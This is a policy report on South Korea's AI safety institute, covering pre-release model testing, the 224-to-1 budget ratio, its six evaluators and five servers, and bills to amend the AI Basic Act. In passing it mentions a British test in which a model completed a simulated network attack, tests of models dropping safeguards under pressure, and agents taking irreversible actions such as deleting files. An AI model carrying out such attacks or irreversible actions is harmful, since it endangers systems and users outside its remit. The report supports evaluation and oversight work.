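The difference between release and use is important for the sovereign AI project. Shin & Kim report that all four teams in the second stage had published their models as open source by 11 August, a week before the ministry announced who would advance. If a test goes badly, a company can postpone a chatbot, but it cannot recall a model that other people have already downloaded, and they may be able to remove its safeguards. An evaluation after release can help warn users and improve the next version, but it comes too late to prevent the release of a dangerous ability.

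Other governments test models earlier, before they are released. Money Today reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI take part in pre-launch evaluations by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's institute received an OpenAI model before release and tested it on a simulated company network with 32 stages. In two of ten attempts, the model completed an attack that would have taken a security expert an estimated 20 hours. Such a result is useful to defenders if they have it before the model is public.

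Copying the American approach might not help with Korean models, though. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials and companies discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the most advanced closed models, whose developers don't release the underlying files. They also discussed leaving out open models, which include all four of the Korean ones.

The science ministry has a simpler option for these. It supplies the contestants with chips and sets the terms of the contest, so it could probably require a safety test before release as a condition of support, without waiting for a new law. Losing time to a test would be a real drawback for the teams in a contest with six-month stages, but the delay would be small if the institute started work before the developers finished the model.

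Because the institute sees models late, it also depends on reports from people who use them. On 12 November 2026, the institute and the ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers who report models' errors and dangerous behaviour. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its research and passes them to the companies concerned. It hopes to open a website for reports from the public as early as the beginning of 2027.

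### Access and an isolated laboratory

Kim still wants access to models before release, and he has also asked the government for an isolated test facility that Korean companies could share. It would have its own testing tools and machines for running models, with no connection to outside networks. The facility is needed because testing is changing. Cybersecurity evaluations used to give a model separate puzzles, but a realistic one now has to let the model search for weaknesses, break into a system and keep going until it reaches a target. If something goes wrong on a connected computer, the model could damage systems unrelated to the test.

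These longer tests need more computing power, and evaluators have to repeat them because an agent may behave differently each time. They also require more kinds of expertise than the institute has. Kim cites AI that helps someone make dangerous chemicals and AI that gets teenagers addicted as examples. He wants specialist companies to do some of the work.

A secure facility could also help with access. Developers guard unreleased models closely, and a laboratory cut off from the internet would reduce the risk of theft or leaks, though it would not oblige developers to bring their models in. In November 2026 the facility was still only a request.

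## Has the push for competitiveness held safety work back?

The South Korean government spends more on AI safety than it did three years ago, but its spending on models and chips has grown much faster, so safety's share has shrunk. The institute is short of testers and computers. Both shortages would cost little to fix compared with what the government spends on chips, so the government's priorities explain them better than a lack of money does.

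### 224 to 1

Lee Ju-hee, a member of the National Assembly's science committee, released the figures behind the charge on 6 October 2026, the day the committee questioned the science minister. She belongs to the president's own Democratic Party. The figures came from the science ministry's draft budget for 2027, as Park Jong-jin (2026) reported in *AI Breaches and Hacking Continue*. The draft gave 6.149 trillion won (about 4.3 billion US dollars) to AI performance and infrastructure, meaning models, computing and data. It gave 27.4 billion won (about 19 million dollars) to safety and trust, which covers safety evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), work on deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessments.

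The ratio between the two is 224 to 1. In 2024 it was 36 to 1, and in 2023 the ministry classed none of its spending as safety and trust.

Lee also gave growth rates for 2027: 116% for performance and infrastructure and 36% for safety and trust. These imply the following amounts for 2026:

6.149 trillion ÷ 2.16 = 2.85 trillion won for performance and infrastructure

27.4 billion ÷ 1.36 = 20.1 billion won for safety and trust

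That makes the ratio of performance to safety funding about 141 to 1. The ratio had nearly quadrupled before the 2027 draft, which widened the gap again by adding about 7 billion won for safety and about 3.3 trillion won for performance.

One purchase accounts for much of the latest jump. The ministry wants 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips, or 385 million won each, according to Seo Hyo-bin's *Science Ministry to Put 9.4 Trillion Won into AI Next Year* (2026). A joint government plan of April 2025 put the cost of the same number of chips at 1.46 trillion won, or 146 million each. The newer chips do far more work, but the comparison shows how much the ratio depends on Nvidia's prices. At the 2025 price, the 2027 ratio would be about 137 to 1, slightly lower than in 2026. Without the purchase, it would be 84 to 1.

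Testing also costs less than building, because it needs skilled people but far fewer machines. To return to a ratio of 36 to 1, the ministry would have to spend about 171 billion won on safety and trust, but South Korea does not have enough testers to spend that much well.

The categories are also imprecise. Seo lists AI models for cybersecurity and tools for detecting AI-driven hacking under the heading for top-class models, and technology against deepfake crime under a heading for regional growth. Lee Hoon-ki, another Democratic lawmaker, used a different measure in September and found that the ministry's money for responding to hacking was equal to 1.6% of its 2026 AI budget (Kang Tae-jin, 2026, *AI Budget 5 Trillion Won*). That is roughly 80 billion won, four times the implied figure for safety and trust, though the two may overlap.

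So the ratio is a poor guide to how much safety work South Korea needs, but it is better evidence of what the government chose to expand. Without the new chips and an 800 billion won data programme, the budget for performance and infrastructure is still about 55 times the safety budget.

### What the Assembly passed

The Assembly approved the national budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. At 825 trillion won, it was the largest ever and 4.1 trillion more than the government had requested (Park Yoon-ho, *Record 825 Trillion Won Budget Passes*, 2026). The ministry's AI budget stayed at 9.4 trillion won (Kim Dong-won, *Government Pours 9.4 Trillion Won into AI*, 2026). Of this, 4.6 trillion will pay for chips, data and talent for a world-class Korean model.

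The ministry's summary has no separate line for safety and trust, so Lee Ju-hee's ratio still describes only the draft. The total is unchanged, but it is rounded to the nearest 100 billion won, so the safety budget could have doubled without changing it.

The ministry has also promised new safety measures for December, according to Edaily's *"Only Stepping on the AI Accelerator?"* (2026). The 2027 budget is now fixed, so large new spending would have to come from another programme or a supplementary budget.

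### Six evaluators and five servers

Lee Jeong-heon, also a Democrat on the science committee, released figures for the institute itself on 28 September, which he had obtained from the ministry and the institute. The evaluation office had seven people, one of whom worked on law and standards, leaving six to test whether models would help with a cyberattack, give out dangerous biological information or drop their safeguards under pressure. The institute's budget for 2026 was 8.9 billion won, about 6 million dollars.

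Kim Dong-won's *Only Six People Evaluate AI Safety in Korea* (2026) sets these numbers beside those of other countries, mostly from Lee's office:

| Country | Budget (won) | Staff | Planned staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 8.9 billion | 6 technical evaluators | – |
| Britain | About 121.6 billion | About 200 in all, over 100 of them technical | – |
| United States | About 23.2 billion | 34 | 80 |
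| Japan | Over 80 billion, after a supplementary budget | 31 | 60 in 2026, about 200 in the long run |

The staff figures are not directly comparable, because South Korea's six are the technical testers in one office, while Britain's 200 are everyone at its institute. The Korean institute also has policy staff and researchers, and The Asia Business Daily reported when the institute opened that it planned to grow from eight people to about 30. The fairest available comparison is between the six testers and Britain's 100 or more technical staff, though the British figure probably includes researchers who do not run evaluations. Japan's funding depends on a supplementary budget, which may not recur.

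Relative to the size of its economy, South Korea spends more on this work than the United States but much less than Britain. The American economy is more than ten times as large as South Korea's, but the American budget for this work is only 2.6 times as large. Britain spends nearly 14 times as much as South Korea, with an economy about twice the size.

The institute has five GPU servers, two of them rented from a commercial cloud. Lee's office says this is too few to thoroughly test models with trillions of parameters. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs a terabyte of memory. A common type of server, with eight Nvidia H100 chips, has 640 gigabytes, so each copy of the model would occupy two servers. Five such servers could run only two copies at once, so tests that repeat long tasks many times would be very slow.

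The institute can test a closed model over the internet, using the developer's computers. To test an open model independently, it generally needs its own computers. The teams in the sovereign AI project publish open models, so the shortage of computers affects the testing of models the government is funding.

The institute's funding has nevertheless been rising. In October 2025 its director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would use "sharply increased funding in 2026" to expand testing and work more with groups such as Scale AI, an American data company (Choonsik Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). The 8.9 billion won is therefore the budget after a large increase.

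The ministry could easily give the institute more computing power by lending it time on the 10,000 new chips it is already buying. One per cent of them, or 100 chips, would be enough for about 12 more servers of eight chips each. Buying that many separately at the budgeted price would cost 38.5 billion won, more than the entire safety and trust budget. Britain's institute has a similar arrangement, with priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion.

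### What companies and their critics want

Kim Dong-won collected reactions to the new budget, and nobody quoted asked for chips or money for safety testing. Business leaders asked for customers and support rather than looser rules. Kim Dong-hwan, head of the AI company 42Maru, wanted the government to create early demand and to judge its spending by how many companies grew. Chae Hyo-geun, vice-chair of the Korea IT Service Industry Association, said software companies would notice little change and that the money should go to firms able to design AI systems properly. Ko Byung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, urged public bodies to buy Korean AI services and reserve some of the new chips for small companies and universities.

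Ko did want the government to address liability for AI's mistakes, copyright, privacy and transparency, since companies run into these issues when they adopt AI. He was asking for clearer rules, which could be either stricter or looser.

Calls for lighter duties are clearer in the National Assembly. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act, according to Ahn Se-jun's *From High-Risk AI Management to Looser Labelling* (2026). A bill from Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 colleagues would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the duty to label AI-generated material. They argue that this would reduce the burden on companies and help the industry grow. A bill from Ahn Cheol-soo of the opposition People Power Party would split the duty, with developers adding a machine-readable label and service providers adding a visible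 one.

Both changes are modest, and neither affects the safety duties of the largest developers. Lawmakers proposed them, so they do not show how hard any company lobbied. Companies have gained more from the government's own restraint. The ministry gave them a grace period on fines, and the National AI Strategy Committee wants lighter duties for businesses that use AI in their products.

Other lawmakers think the Act protects people too little. A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the small, left-wing Progressive Party and ten colleagues would classify AI as "high-impact" if it strongly influences how employers place workers, assign tasks and manage staff. The Act uses that category for AI that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. The bill's supporters worry about excessive control over workers and job security. A separate bill would add children and teenagers to the groups the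 government must protect from AI's harms.

Kim Myung-joo told Kim Dong-won in November that people who never use AI can be harmed by a task somebody else gave to an agent. He wants a person to approve actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money. He also wants developers to keep records so that investigators can find out what went wrong, and he would like a procedure for getting those records to South Korea when an accident abroad harms Korean users.

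### The case for catching up first

The government first defends its approach on national security grounds. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, told a cabinet meeting in August that AI models were now "national security itself", Kim Dong-won reported.

Kim Myung-joo makes a similar argument for safety, saying that South Korea must quickly acquire both frontier technology and the ability to evaluate it if it wants a say in international rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body that could start as early as the end of 2026 and would set safety standards for frontier models. Governments that can examine such models themselves will have better grounds for challenging the companies' standards.

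Britain's experience supports the second half of his argument more than the first. Kim regards Britain as the leader in evaluation technology. According to Kim Dong-won, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice-chair, said in October that Britain was well placed to lead on international safety standards because it had a specialist institute and good relations with Washington. The British institute has been examining Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's influence in this field comes largely from its testers, though it helps that Google DeepMind is based in London.

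Safety requirements also burden companies, and Kim Myung-joo hopes to reduce that burden by having foreign governments accept Korean test results. Small developers trying to catch up with American and Chinese rivals have few people to spare for paperwork, and rules written too early may target the wrong danger.

These are good reasons to be careful about new duties, but they do not explain why the institute has only six technical evaluators, since the state can hire more without requiring anything of companies. South Korea could delay every fine in the Act and still triple the institute's technical staff. The export plan also needs a stronger institute because it depends on rigorous tests.

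### Taking the institute out of ETRI

Lee Jeong-heon wants the Assembly to amend the Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and control over hiring. He argues that as part of ETRI it cannot recruit enough specialists or evaluate models independently. The proposal was still a call for an amendment when Kim Dong-won reported on it again in October.

Independence would end the awkward arrangement of housing the state's safety testers in the same organisation as researchers who build AI. The institute would no longer have to compete with ETRI's other work for money and posts. It could also run its own recruitment. Its *AISI Career* page currently sends applicants to ETRI's site.

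But the right to hire is of limited use without the money to pay people. The science ministry recently tried to recruit 26 AI specialists for a team that builds public services. Eleven passed, four withdrew, and the ministry expects to appoint the other seven, Seo Hyo-bin reported in November. For 23 of the posts, the normal pay ceiling was below 100 million won a year, while AI staff at large companies can earn 200 million won with bonuses. The comparison is inexact because ETRI's researchers are not civil servants, but the institute has to recruit from the same market.

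South Korea may also have too few specialists to hire. Park Ji-hwan, head of the AI reliability company ThinkforBL, says the country has training programmes for AI, chips and cybersecurity but no proper one for specialists in AI reliability. His company sells such training, so he has a commercial interest in the matter.

A separate institute would need its own administrators, and it would lose some of the protection of a large parent. A small body with its own line in the budget is an easy target for cuts. In response to the ministry's recruitment trouble, for example, the opposition demanded that the Assembly cancel the team's whole 2027 operating budget of 6.8 billion won, about three-quarters of the safety institute's budget this year.

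Even if the institute left ETRI, the science ministry would probably still supervise it and set its budget while promoting Korean models. To make the institute independent of the ministry, the amendment would have to move it to another part of government or protect its funding and its right to publish. Independence would not give it access to unreleased models unless the Assembly added that power.

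### Letting the state designate dangerous models

On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed a different remedy, a bill that would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. They argue that the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacks a proper system for managing dangerous models and responding to the cyberthreats they pose.

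The bill would fill a gap in the Act, whose duties for the most powerful models depend partly on how much computation a developer used in training. A smaller model can still be dangerous if it is unusually good at hacking, and under Kim Sung-won's approach the state could act based on what the model can do.

Officials would need evidence to make that judgement, and the six evaluators would be an obvious source. Ahn Se-jun's report mentions no role for the institute and no duty on developers to submit models before release. If officials had to wait until a model was public, designation would come too late for an open model. Designation would also be harder to enforce against foreign developers than against Korean ones, who could then complain that the law penalised them for being based in Korea.

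Companies would also have reason to object to a vague definition. A designation could drive away customers, and a developer would want to know in advance which test results would lead to one and how to appeal. The bill is also in tension with the strategy committee's preference against new duties, unless it qualifies under the exception for urgent risks from misuse.

On 7 August, when Ahn wrote, seven of the nine bills were still with the science committee and two were still open for public comment. Two bills are narrower than Kim Sung-won's and might be easier to pass. One, from Kim Hyun, a Democrat, would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems, which is close to what the institute's director wants. The other, from Chae Hyun-il, also a Democrat, would require a security review before a public body uses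 AI. That would give the state a reason to test systems early without delaying any company's release, but somebody would have to carry out the reviews.
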